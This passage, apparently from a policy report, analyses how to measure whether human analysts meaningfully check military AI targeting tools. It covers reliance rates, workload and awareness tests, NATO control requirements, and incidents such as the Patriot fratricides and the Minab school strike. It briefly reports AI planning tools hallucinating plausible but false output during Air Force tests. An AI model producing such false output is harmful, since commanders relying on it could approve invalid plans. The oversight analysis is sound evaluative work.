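If the analyst only reconsiders after a disagreement, the team's result depends on 200 images. On 150 of them the analyst should switch to the AI's answer, and on 50 the analyst should hold firm. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, introduced a rate for each situation. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is how often a person who is wrong switches to correct advice. Relative self-reliance (RSR) is how often a person who is right resists wrong advice. As fractions:

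$$\text{RAIR} = \frac{\text{switches to correct advice}}{\text{cases with the person wrong and the AI right}}$$

$$\text{RSR} = \frac{\text{correct answers kept}}{\text{cases with the person right and the AI wrong}}$$

An ideal user scores 1 on both. If this analyst scores 0.6 on both, they keep 780 correct answers (the 750 that the AI agrees with and 30 of the other 50) and gain 90 from the AI, so the team gets 870 right. This is augmentation without synergy, because the AI alone gets 900.

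In general, the team gets $750 + 150 \times \text{RAIR} + 50 \times \text{RSR}$ images right. With RSR at 60%, synergy requires a RAIR above 80%. Perfect scores on both rates would give 950 correct images. The team would still get the other 50 wrong because the analyst and the AI agree on the wrong answer.

In this formula, a percentage point of RAIR adds three times as many correct answers as a point of RSR, so the easiest way to raise the team's accuracy is to get the analyst to accept more advice. If the analyst accepts nearly everything, with a RAIR of 98% and an RSR of 2%, the team gets 750 + 147 + 1 = 898 right, up from 870. But the analyst now overrules only one of the AI's 100 wrong answers, down from 30. A project manager who looks only at accuracy will see an improvement, and may still list the analyst as a safeguard when rating the residual risk.

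If all errors are equally serious, the more compliant analyst does better, with 102 errors against the more sceptical analyst's 130, and the ministry might reasonably question whether it needs an analyst. But the two make different kinds of error. The sceptical analyst gives up a correct answer for wrong advice 20 times and rejects correct advice 60 times, while the compliant analyst gives up a correct answer 49 times and rejects correct advice three times. Scepticism is therefore better if an error of the first kind is more than about twice as serious as one of the second. That could easily be the case if the AI tends to mark civilian trucks and the analyst tends to miss tanks. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest composite scores that include the expected cost of each kind of error.

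### Where the reliance rates mislead

To calculate either rate, a tester has to know what the person would have answered without advice. Experimenters therefore ask for an answer, show the AI's answer, and let the participant revise. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies, 20 of which used a procedure of this kind. But an analyst using a tool like Maven may see the software's mark before forming any view, and having to commit to an answer first could make people more sceptical in the test than they are at work. A tester could instead give the advice to only one of two groups, but comparing the groups shows only the average effect of the advice, not which answers it changed.

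Neither rate includes images on which the person and the AI initially agree, even if both are wrong. An older approach includes them, counting over-reliance whenever the person's final answer matches a wrong answer from the AI, and under-reliance whenever the person's final answer rejects a right one. For the analyst with two rates of 60%, over-reliance is 70% of the AI's wrong answers (50 + 20 out of 100) and under-reliance is about 7% of its right ones (60 out of 900). The same behaviour therefore looks balanced on the first pair of measures but very trusting on the older pair. Researchers haven't settled on one approach. Raees and Papangelis found ten studies using each, and two using a third. Some studies also report how often the final answer matches the AI's. For this analyst the figure is 91%, but it doesn't show whether the analyst was right to agree.

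A precise estimate of RSR requires a large test, because few of the images count towards it. The RSR of 60% comes from only 50 of the 1,000 images, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 46% to 74%. A test with 100 images would contain about five relevant cases. A more accurate AI produces fewer relevant cases, so the test has to be larger still. If the AI were wrong on ten images in 1,000 and the analyst alone would have got half of those right, a tester would need 10,000 images to collect 50 cases. Testers can plant extra errors instead, but analysts who see frequent errors will probably become more suspicious of the AI than they would be in service.

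Testers also need to know the right answer, which they have for a labelled archive of images but often lack for real operations. After the 2019 raid in Syria, the US military rejected the survivor's claim of harm, so a tester working from the records would have no undisputed answer to score that decision against.

Ministries can't simply take target values from the published experiments either. In the review by Raees and Papangelis, 20 of the 22 studies used novices and seven simulated the AI. Trained analysts using a real system under fire would probably have different rates.

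### Separating skill from willingness to raise the alarm

An analyst can find more military vehicles by looking more carefully or simply by answering "yes" more often. Signal detection theory separates the two. The tester records the hit rate (the share of real military vehicles that the analyst marks) and the false alarm rate (the share of images without one that the analyst marks anyway). Sensitivity is then

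$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false alarm rate})$$

where $z$ converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. A score of zero means the analyst is guessing.

If half of the 1,000 images contain a military vehicle, an analyst with an 80% hit rate and a 20% false alarm rate gets 800 right and has a d' of 0.84 − (−0.84) = 1.68. An AI with a 90% hit rate and a 10% false alarm rate has a d' of 2.56. If a commander tells the analyst not to miss anything, the analyst's hit rate could rise to 90%, but with d' unchanged, the false alarm rate would rise to about 34%. The analyst would be no better at telling which images contain a military vehicle, and would mark 172 images without one instead of 100.

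Testers can also measure how well people detect the AI's errors. A hit is then overruling the AI when it is wrong, and a false alarm is overruling it when it is right. The analyst with two reliance rates of 60% overrules 30 of 100 wrong answers and 60 of 900 right ones, which gives a d' of about 0.98. This d' measures the ability to tell correct advice from wrong advice, which Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) note people often lack. They also note that explanations have rarely helped as much as expected.

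The most common mistake with d' is to forget how rare the targets are. Sensitivity can be the same in a test and in the field, even though each mark is much less likely to be correct in the field. If only 100 of 10,000 images contain a military vehicle, the AI, with its 90% hit rate and 10% false alarm rate, marks 90 of them correctly and 990 other images incorrectly. About one mark in twelve is then correct, compared with nine in ten in the balanced test. The d' calculation also assumes bell-shaped distributions with equal spread, and it fails when either rate is 0% or 100%, because z is then infinite and testers need to apply a correction.

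If analysts review only the images the AI has marked, they can remove false alarms but cannot find a vehicle the AI missed. A tester has to show them some unmarked images to learn whether the team misses anything an analyst would have found.

### Workload and situation awareness

Accuracy scores show that a team made errors but not why. Overload is one possible reason, and the most widely used measure of it is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland developed for aviation research in the 1980s. After a task, operators rate six things on a scale from 0 to 100: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration, and how poorly they think they performed. In the original version, they also choose from each possible pair of items the one that contributed more to their workload. Each item's weight is the number of times it was chosen, out of 15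 comparisons.

An analyst might give these ratings, with weights in brackets: mental demand 80 (5), time pressure 70 (4), effort 60 (3), performance 40 (2), frustration 50 (1) and physical demand 10 (0). The weighted score is 990 / 15 = 66. Many researchers skip the weights and take the plain average, about 52 here. A requirement such as "workload below 60" means little unless it specifies which version to use, and even then there is no generally accepted score at which people start to fail.

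For teams with an AI, a low workload score is a bigger worry than a high one, because an analyst who accepts nearly everything the AI suggests probably has an easy shift and will report one. An assessor should therefore check whether the analyst still catches errors before treating a fall in workload as an improvement. Workload ratings also depend on memory and on how each person uses the scale. Zhang, Ketenci Argın and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring the effect of mental workload and explanations on appropriate AI reliance*, used EEG, which records the brain's electrical activity, to study workload and reliance in a laboratory. EEG avoids the need for self-ratings, but it seems hard to use in a busy headquarters.

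Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what will probably happen next. Mica Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) tests it in a simulator. The tester freezes the simulation at moments the operator cannot predict, blanks the screens and asks, for example, where the friendly units are, which vehicle is a threat and which vehicle will reach the bridge first. The tester then scores the answers against the simulator's record, usually as the percentage correct for each type of question.

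SAGAT is more objective than asking operators how aware they felt, since people don't know what they have failed to notice. But its questions partly test memory, and an analyst who knows where to find a unit's position on the display may work well without remembering it. Freezing the simulation to ask them interrupts the task, and people who expect questions about fuel will start to watch the fuel gauge. SAGAT also needs a simulator that holds the true state of the world, which rules out real operations. For a team with an AI, a tester should add questions about the machine, such as which sensor it has lost or which area it has not yet searched, because an operator could know the battlefield well without knowing that the software is working from yesterday's images.

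### Trust ratings and what people do

Trust questionnaires are popular and cheap to run. Operators rate statements such as "I can rely on the system", often on a seven-point scale, and the tester averages the answers. The average measures an attitude, whereas reliance is a behaviour, and Raees and Papangelis argue that trust ratings do not show whether reliance is appropriate. People may give a high rating to a system that tends to agree with them, whether or not it is right. They may also use a system they distrust because they have no alternative. For example, a junior analyst may need it to meet a quota.

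An average rating is a particularly poor measure of calibrated trust, which depends on how reliable the AI is in the case at hand. Suppose the AI is right 98% of the time about tanks in open desert and 60% of the time about pickup trucks in towns. An analyst who accepts 90% of its marks in both settings is too sceptical in the desert and far too trusting in town. This analyst could have the same trust score, say five out of seven, as one who adjusts perfectly to each setting. To tell them apart, the tester has to group the cases by difficulty and compare the analyst's acceptance rate with the AI's reliability in each group.

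Questionnaire ratings are weak evidence that a human check works, but they can still help testers decide what to investigate. For example, operators who catch most of the errors but say they distrust the system may stop using it after the trial.

### Turning meaningful human control into tests

Good scores on all of these measures would not prove that people control the system. An analyst might understand the situation perfectly but have only three seconds to act, or no "reject" button. HFM-330, a NATO research group, tried to define meaningful human control in terms that engineers can specify and testers can check. Its final report, the NATO Science and Technology Organization's *Human Systems Integration for Meaningful Human Control Over AI-Based Systems*, appeared in December 2025. The report presents 17 possible approaches, from technical design to training, according to GovConExec's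 *NATO Report Examines Meaningful Human Control in Military AI Systems*.

Boardman and McNeish, of the British defence laboratory Dstl, explain the method in *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*. Boardman was a member of HFM-330. In the group's working description, people have control if they can make "informed choices in sufficient time" to bring about the effects they want and prevent those they don't. An earlier NATO team had divided control into six dimensions, each a matter of degree. HFM-330 wrote example requirements for each dimension, with bracketed placeholders for the values. One requires the system to provide "[sufficient time]" for a trained person to understand the situation, predict what the system will do, decide and act. Each project has to replace the placeholders with measurable criteria and design a test for each, usually with real users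 in a live or simulated setting.

For the image analyst, the six dimensions might lead to checks like these:

| Dimension | Possible check |
|---|---|
| Freedom of choice | Does rejecting a mark take more steps than accepting it? |
| Ability to change the system's behaviour | If the analyst excludes a district, does the AI stop marking vehicles there? |
| Time to decide and act | How long do analysts need to find planted errors, and how long do they have at the busiest moment? |
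| Understanding of the situation | SAGAT questions about the area |
| Understanding of the system | If testers degrade the images, does the analyst notice the AI's results getting worse? |
| Ability to predict the system | Can the analyst say beforehand which images the AI will get wrong? |

Testers have to fill in the blanks in the check on time with care, because the result can depend on the period they measure. Three hundred proposals spread evenly over a day leave a single analyst nearly five minutes for each, but if 60 of them arrive within 20 minutes, the analyst has 20 seconds for each. If analysts need 45 seconds to find most planted errors, the system passes on the daily average but fails during those 20 minutes.

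HFM-330 spreads the checks over the life of the system. Designers decide which functions to give to people and review that decision as usability results come in. Testers examine control across the full range of intended uses and when the system is connected to other systems. Commanders and operators train for the particular operation and set limits on where, when and how the system may act. After missions, units review how people actually used the system and report any loss of control. Retraining the model or moving it to a new environment should prompt another review.

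This broad view is useful because live supervision is sometimes impossible. An enemy may jam communications, or a defensive weapon may have to react faster than a person can. People then have to exercise control by setting limits in advance. A tester would need to check whether those limits hold and whether the people who set them could foresee what would happen within them. Testing the operator's reaction time would be pointless in such a case.

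The example requirements cover what the technology must make possible. A system could meet all of them while a tired analyst approves everything, so they should be paired with a measure of behaviour, such as RSR. Boardman and McNeish also accept that specific methods need much more work. NATO's questions are good, but they do not yet have pass marks.

Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025), most of them from the Pentagon's digital and AI office, propose in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* that each programme state explicit claims about its system, support them with evidence, and keep checking them once the system is in use. A programme could claim, for example, that when the system makes a wrong mark that trained analysts would have judged correctly alone, they overrule it at least 60% of the time. But the framework leaves many details open, including the choice of risk assessment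 methods, so a programme that didn't make this claim would not have to test it.

### Are the people ready?

In *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, Browne and Bailey (2025) propose readiness criteria with a separate heading for operators. Browne is a US Air Force test pilot and programme manager, and Bailey teaches at the National Intelligence University. The American military already rates new technology on a nine-step scale of technology readiness levels, from basic principles to proven use in operations. Browne and Bailey object that a prototype can do well on this scale and still fail on unfamiliar inputs, or when used by people who don't understand it.

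They add five criteria, and a system should meet a minimum standard on each:

- Alignment: the AI's behaviour matches the commander's intent and the rules of engagement.
- Justified confidence: test results, including results with people in the loop, support relying on it.
- Governance: named people are accountable, and somebody monitors the system after fielding.
- Data readiness: the training and test data represent the conditions of use.
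- Human readiness: operators and commanders know how to use the AI and when to doubt it.

To assess human readiness, Browne and Bailey suggest recording the percentage of operators who have qualified on the system, holding a tabletop exercise with leaders, running a limited trial deployment, and surveying users on whether they know the AI's accuracy and limits. At a minimum, key personnel should complete training before the first deployment. Browne and Bailey want independent evaluators to do the assessment because developers tend to be optimistic.

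The proposal's main advance is that a technically excellent system could fail because its users aren't ready. But its "Human Readiness Level" doesn't define a set of levels, and some of the suggested evidence measures effort. A unit can have a 100% qualification rate and still have an RSR of 2%. The best evidence it suggests is certification in a simulator, where operators have to respond correctly in scenarios with the AI. If evaluators planted errors in those scenarios, certification would provide some evidence of how well operators check the AI.

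An assessment should also test each operator together with the AI. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2025) used a statistical model to separate a person's ability alone from their ability with an AI, allowing for task difficulty. The two abilities were distinct in data on 667 people. People who were better at taking another's perspective did better with the AI, but not alone. A unit that gives its AI tools to the analysts with the best solo scores may therefore be choosing the wrong people.

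### Headquarters, long deployments and teams of teams

In 2021 a US National Academies committee chaired by Endsley reviewed human-AI teaming for the US Air Force and listed better measures among the research needs. Single-operator tests have improved a lot, but even combined they still don't test a military organisation.

In a headquarters, an analyst's mark may pass to a targeting officer, a lawyer and a commander. If each of these three catches half of the wrong marks when tested alone, and they judge independently, one in eight wrong marks would be expected to get past all of them. But up to half could get through if the lawyer assumes that the targeting officer has checked the vehicle, and the commander assumes that the lawyer has. Testers can't tell from individual scores which result is closer to the truth. INSS's *Losing the Loop*, from the US National Defense University, names passive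 oversight and diffuse responsibility as the most dangerous conditions, but it proposes a model of command, not a way to measure them.

Evaluators could plant errors in a staff exercise and track how far each one gets towards a simulated strike. This is probably the best available test, but it is expensive and produces little data. If ten exercises each contained one planted error and the staff caught all ten, the true rate of missed errors could still be as high as 26% at the usual 95% confidence level.

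Performance is also hard to measure over long deployments, because people, software and enemies all change. *AutoAnalysis* does not establish how working with AI affects learning, skill retention or organisational performance over time. Few experiments follow users even through a single session. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) looked at 74 studies and found ten in which participants learned whether they had been right. Only three of those tracked how participants' use of the AI changed from trial to trial.

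The augmentation score can rise as people lose skill. Suppose the analyst's solo result falls from 800 images to 740 after a year of relying on the AI, while the team still gets 870. Measured against the analyst's current solo result, augmentation rises from 70 images to 130. But the team performs no better, and the unit would do worse than before if the AI failed. Testers should keep the original solo result as a second baseline and repeat the solo test regularly.

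When several human-machine teams are connected, Boardman and McNeish warn, people can control each system separately and still lose control of the combination, because connected systems may behave in ways that nobody expected. For example, an analyst accepts a mistaken mark, a second system treats it as a confirmed sighting, and that system's output reaches the first analyst as fresh evidence. Every operator may have acted sensibly on the information available. Chiou and Lee, in *Meaningful Control in Human-AI Systems*, observe that more capable and interactive AI already fits poorly with the older model of one person supervising a machine with a well-defined task. To find the circular sighting in this example, a tester would need to trace a piece of information through several units and their software, and someone with authority over all of them would have to order the test.

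## What experiments and incidents show about human-machine teams

Most experiments on people working with an AI were done in civilian laboratories. On average, people scored higher with the AI than without it, but the pair did worse than the better of the two working alone. The military evidence consists of a few experiments and some well-studied accidents. In those accidents, somebody had the authority to stop the mistake but didn't, often for reasons that the experiments leave out.

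### The average human-AI team

Vaccaro and colleagues screened 5,126 papers for their 2024 review and kept 74, which reported 106 experiments and 370 effect sizes. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023, and each measured the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. On average, the teams beat the person alone by 0.64 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74), which the review calls augmentation. They did not achieve synergy, because they fell 0.23 standard deviations (0.07 to 0.39) short of whichever did better alone, the person or the AI.

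The result depended heavily on who was better at the task. Where the person alone beat the AI, the team beat the person by 0.46. Where the AI was better, the team fell 0.54 short of it. One research group in the review gave people from the same pool the same interface and an AI that was 73% accurate, and changed only the task:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
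| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI. They didn't test this directly, but it fits both rows.

The kind of task mattered too. Teams lost 0.27 on decision tasks, where participants choose between fixed options, and gained 0.19 on creation tasks such as writing text. The gain could be chance, because its interval (−0.09 to 0.48) includes zero, but the difference between the two kinds of task is statistically significant. Marking vehicles in images is a decision task. Drafting a plan of attack is closer to creation, though a commander who then chooses between drafts is doing a decision task.

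Two safeguards that a project team might list, showing users an explanation and showing them the AI's confidence in its answer, made no significant difference to the human-AI team's performance. In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, which is also how analysts use a tool like Maven. Only three experiments divided the task between person and AI beforehand. Their average gain was 0.22, but the interval, from −0.42 to 0.87, is so wide that it's hard to learn much from the result.

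The figure of −0.23 is a poor forecast for a particular team, because about 98% of the variation in the results comes from real differences between the experiments rather than sampling error. The pattern by relative skill is more useful, and it probably matters more now than it did in 2023. Newer models outperform people at more tasks, so more teams will resemble those in which adding a person lowered the score. The *AutoAnalysis* collection of 2026 is much larger but has fewer than half as many results that include the AI working alone, so it probably isn't enough to determine how synergy has changed.

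Maven may once have been a favourable case of this pattern. According to 2024 Pentagon data cited by Air Force Times, it identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, against 84% for human analysts, and less than 30% of the time in conditions such as bad weather. Analysts who were that much more accurate than the software could improve its results a lot. If a later version becomes more accurate than the analysts, they could make the results worse, even if they and their procedure stay the same.

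### Friendly or enemy aircraft

The largest experiment on automation bias in a military task, Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), resembles an analyst's work with such a tool. It surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries including the United States, China and Russia. Participants used the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to judge whether it was friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with seven or ten seconds for each image. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomised whether the advice was right and whether its source was described as extensively tested or still in testing.

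Participants who knew the least about AI switched their answer after AI advice 20% of the time. The rate peaked at 25% among people with a moderate background in AI and fell to 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it.

But switching may be reasonable. The average participant got 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely better than a coin toss, and someone who is guessing has good reason to defer to a well-tested aid. The curve therefore shows who relies on AI more, but it is weaker evidence of who relies on it too much.

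In a follow-up study, *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The comparison used only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the AI's answer against the image. Cadets switched to wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the civilians. When the researchers looked only at trials with wrong advice and adjusted for background, age, sex and practice scores, the rates were 8.3% and 18.2%.

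This is encouraging, and West Point's training in AI and military decisions may well explain some of it. But the study can't isolate the effect of that training, because the cadets had also chosen a military career, took the survey three years after the civilians and were much better at the task in practice (77% right against 52%).

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin also report that both groups rejected right advice in about 45% of trials, and conclude that people discount correct advice more than they accept wrong advice. That conclusion looks doubtful, because the AI was right in only about half of the trials. For rejections to reach 45% of all trials, people would have had to reject right advice about nine times in ten. The 516 cadet trials also roughly match the total number of easier rounds with AI advice (236 × 5 × 4/9 ≈ 524). The count of rejections therefore apparently includes cadets who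 had agreed with the AI from the start and had nothing to switch to.

Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested. The study treats this as a sign of good calibration, but the label had no connection with accuracy in the experiment. Trusting such a label may help cadets when it is honest, but it may also mislead them if a supplier exaggerates.

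The AI's age matters less here than in the review because the "AI" was a scripted recommendation, but its accuracy matters more. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin cite an earlier finding by Lyell and Coiera that people make more automation bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varies. A current tool that is right 98% of the time could therefore get less scrutiny than the adviser in this experiment. The experiment also tested cadets, not serving officers. Paul Lushenko has surveyed American military personnel and found some trust in AI in principle and caution about its proper use, but attitudes don't show how well officers catch errors.

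### The Air Force's planning experiments

In 2025 the US Air Force ran a series of experiments called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). It tested commercial AI tools on battle management, the work of deciding which forces to send against which threats. In DASH 2 the tools produced recommendations in less than ten seconds and generated 30 times as many options as human-only teams, as Henley (2025) reported in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed, accuracy*. The Air Force said that two vendors each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, with accuracy on par with human performance.

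These numbers also show how little a person can check. A planner who spent ten seconds on each of 6,000 solutions would need almost 17 hours. In one case, 70% of a tool's recommendations were valid. At that rate, 1,800 of the 6,000 would be invalid, and someone would have to find them or trust the software to rank them last.

In the DASH 3 experiment in September 2025, AI tools and people each produced complete courses of action, with routes, fuel, timing and risk. The tools took under a minute and people took about 19 minutes. The best tools produced viable plans 97% of the time, compared with 48% for people, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026) adds that Air Force training doesn't typically cover such a scenario, so planners with relevant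 practice might have done better. Part of the best tools' lead may also be luck, because they were picked from several after the test.

Despite the name of the series, the headline comparison is between people and machines working separately, so it does not show how well planners do with the tool. The review by Vaccaro and colleagues gives some reason to worry about that. If planners alone produce viable plans half the time, they may struggle to recognise the 3% of the tool's plans that would fail. However, checking a plan may be easier than writing one in a hurry, and the review found better results for creation tasks.

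The tools also hallucinated, giving plausible but false output. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* contrasts the enthusiastic DASH 2 press release with a more measured assessment at a conference a few days later.

### Patriot and Aegis

The US Army's Patriot and the US Navy's Aegis are air-defence systems that track aircraft and missiles by radar and guide interceptors to shoot them down. Crews can identify targets themselves, let the software identify them but require approval before it fires, or let it fire unless somebody intervenes. The two systems work so similarly that researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) could compare how the services used them. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes the Army as relying more on the machine and the Navy as relying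 more on its sailors.

Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot, because crews have very little time to decide whether to fire at a ballistic missile. Critics said the crews' training relied on rote drills and neglected judgement, and Patriot's success in the 1991 Gulf War gave crews little reason to doubt the system. On Aegis ships, several qualified sailors help identify each contact. A Navy training manual warned them that the equipment for telling friend from foe might be malfunctioning.

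On 23 March 2003 a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission over Iraq. The shootdown killed Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams, and an inquiry found faults in the identification logic, procedures and equipment, according to Small Wars Journal's *Algorithmic Fratricide* (2025). Another Patriot later shot down a US Navy F-18, bringing the deaths to three. Breaking Defense notes that the Army had by then introduced measures meant to put people firmly in control. In some of the friendly-fire incidents, Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a human operator approved firing on the wrong target.

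Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* reports that Patriot crews faced nine ballistic missile attacks in the first 30 days, while the coalition flew 41,000 sorties. Patriot batteries fired at 11 targets, two of which were friendly aircraft. The error rate was about one in 20,000 sorties but nearly one in five targets, and an operator who has just been told to fire needs to know the second figure.

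The Navy's approach failed in the opposite way in 1988, when the USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed nearly 300 people. The ship's Aegis system had correctly identified a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew, which was fighting Iranian ships at the time, reported a descending military one. The comparison shows that two services can give people very different roles around almost the same technology. It can't show which approach is safer, because there were so few accidents and their circumstances were so different.

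Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, puts more weight on how the military buys and develops software. His cases include the *Vincennes* and the 2003 Patriot losses. He also describes an earlier Patriot failure in which long continuous operation made the tracking less precise. Specialists knew about the fault and had written a patch, but didn't prioritise it because they doubted that crews would run the computer for so long. This explanation is compatible with CSET's. In 2005 the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory body, criticised Patriot's operating philosophy and protocols as well as its displays and software.

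### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli attack on Iran, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab. The strike killed more than 150 people, about 120 of them children, according to Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026). Some counts are higher.

The UN mission found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed a war crime. Its members are experts commissioned by the UN's top human rights body, as Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible U.S. war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026) explains, and their standard of proof is lower than a criminal court's. Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, says the mission blamed a reckless failure to verify the target, but he thinks it could have argued its case more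 fully.

American responsibility for the strike is well supported. The weapon was a Tomahawk, which no other country in the conflict is known to operate, and a preliminary US military inquiry reportedly found American forces likely responsible, according to Just Security. The cause is less certain, because the public account of the inquiry comes from journalists. The school building once belonged to the neighbouring naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. Human Rights Watch's *Iran US School Attack Findings Show Need for Reform Accountability* (2026) cites a *New York Times* report that officers at US Central Command created the coordinates from outdated intelligence data.

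Accounts of the failed check rest on weaker evidence, much of it from anonymous sources:

- Three sources told CNN that officials had bypassed repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).
- The military missed a note saying that the site was a school, according to a *Los Angeles Times* investigation that The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises. The note sat in an ageing target system whose automated replacement is years behind schedule.
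- Satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance. But reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared new images with old ones, according to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*.

If these accounts are right, a person could have reviewed the target carefully and still approved it.

Nobody has shown that AI chose the school in Minab. American forces used Maven widely in the campaign, but officials called an AI cause unlikely, and Semafor's sources blamed people. Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* objects that human error can't be separated so neatly from the systems that shape how people process intelligence. This suspicion is reasonable, especially since faster targeting leaves less time to question an old entry, but it is unproven. Testing how accurately Maven recognises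 vehicles would not have helped, whether or not AI contributed, because the reported error was in a database.

### How human checks fail

The most obvious problem is time. Patriot's designers could keep an operator in the sequence, but that operator would still have little time to assess a ballistic missile. An operator who can't examine the evidence in time will either accept the machine's answer or reject it on instinct.

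A high volume of targets can have the same effect even when no single decision is urgent. American forces reportedly struck nearly 2,000 targets in the first four days of the Iran campaign, or about 500 a day. If a fresh comparison of satellite images took 30 minutes per target (an invented figure), checking them all would take 250 hours a day, which is the work of about 31 analysts on eight-hour shifts. According to The Decoder, the *Wall Street Journal* warned that the mechanisms for human review were underfunded.

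The evidence on skill loss comes mainly from aviation. In 2009 ice on Air France Flight 447 led to inconsistent speed readings, the autopilot shut off, and the crew stalled the aircraft. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita describe a confusing flood of alerts and a concern that automation had left pilots with too little practice at flying in difficult conditions. Analysts could lose their skill at recognising vehicles in a similar way, though this accident can't show how quickly. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* points out that AI tools are attractive because they lighten the mental load, but that this also encourages people to hand over their judgement.

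Responsibility becomes unclear when several people handle the same information. In the reported account of Minab, an intelligence agency supplied the data, officers at a military command turned it into coordinates, and reviewers relied on both. Each could assume that somebody else had confirmed what the building was. Responsibility can also become unclear between one person and one machine, as it did when Patriot operators confirmed the wrong targets.

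*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a system is in the field. The F-18 loss fits that view, since it followed new safety measures. But the contrast between Patriot and Aegis suggests that training and doctrine still give a commander considerable room to influence oversight.

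### The case that AI reduces error and harm

People make terrible mistakes without AI, and sometimes by ignoring it. The *Vincennes* is the best example, because the crew might have saved nearly 300 lives by trusting the machine. The average gain of 0.64 over people alone is strong evidence that an AI can reduce a person's errors, even when the two together perform worse than the AI alone.

Minab is also an argument for more automation. Some targeting experts told the *Los Angeles Times* that software could compare target lists with public sources such as Google Maps and flag anomalies. Such a check might catch a school that appeared on a public map but was listed as a military building in an old database. The software could repeat the comparison for every target each morning, which a tired reviewer could not.

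AI can also free people for this work. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin recount that before 2026, about 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of an Iraq war targeting cell of more than 2,000. A commander could assign some of the people freed to verification or use the extra capacity to strike more targets.

This evidence makes a good case for some uses of AI, but none of it measures civilian harm. The laboratory studies counted correct answers, DASH counted viable plans, and the automated map check is only a proposal. A ministry that claims its targeting tool protects civilians would need to compare both civilian harm per strike and the total number of strikes with and without the tool.

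### From the laboratory to combat

In the West Point study, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 8.3% of the relevant trials. An assessor estimating residual risk can't infer from this that trained analysts, or even the cadets themselves, would catch about 92% of a tool's errors. The study counts people as following bad advice only if they switch their answer, so it leaves out those who independently make the same error as the AI. If cadets were as accurate in the test as in practice, they started with the right answer 77% of the time and abandoned it in about 8% of cases. They therefore caught roughly 69% of the errors and missed 31%, nearly four times the 8% that the study counts.

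The confidence interval on the 8.3%, from 4.4% to 12.1%, covers only chance variation among similar cadets doing the same task. It doesn't account for combat conditions such as fatigue, an enemy who uses camouflage, or a commander who wants 500 targets by morning.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin excluded the rounds with harder images because one identifying feature was hidden and participants couldn't verify the AI's answer. Those rounds may be the most relevant to war. The reviewers in Minab were reportedly in much the same position, with old data and nothing to contradict it. Training in scepticism does little for people who have no independent evidence, so an assessor should find out what information the reviewer has that the machine and its database lack.

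A bad laboratory result is usually more informative than a good one. If analysts miss most planted errors in a quiet room with plenty of time, the assessor has little reason to count them as a safeguard in combat, although real stakes might make some of them more careful. A good result suggests only that similar people can catch similar errors when they have the time and evidence to check. Before lowering a risk rating because of it, the assessor would need to show that the unit will have that time and evidence even on its busiest day.

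## Why states race and what racing does to safety

A unit has less time to check its AI's output when its ministry is in a hurry, and ministries often cite a rival to justify the hurry. Rivalry can do harm in two ways, and an assessor needs different evidence for each. A state may acquire more weapons because its rival has, and it may take less care over each weapon to field it first.

### How each side's arms drive the other's

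Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist, began writing equations for the causes of war while he served in an ambulance unit during the First World War. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, describes the result as an action-reaction process between two countries, whose levels of arms are x and y:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = ky - ax + g$$

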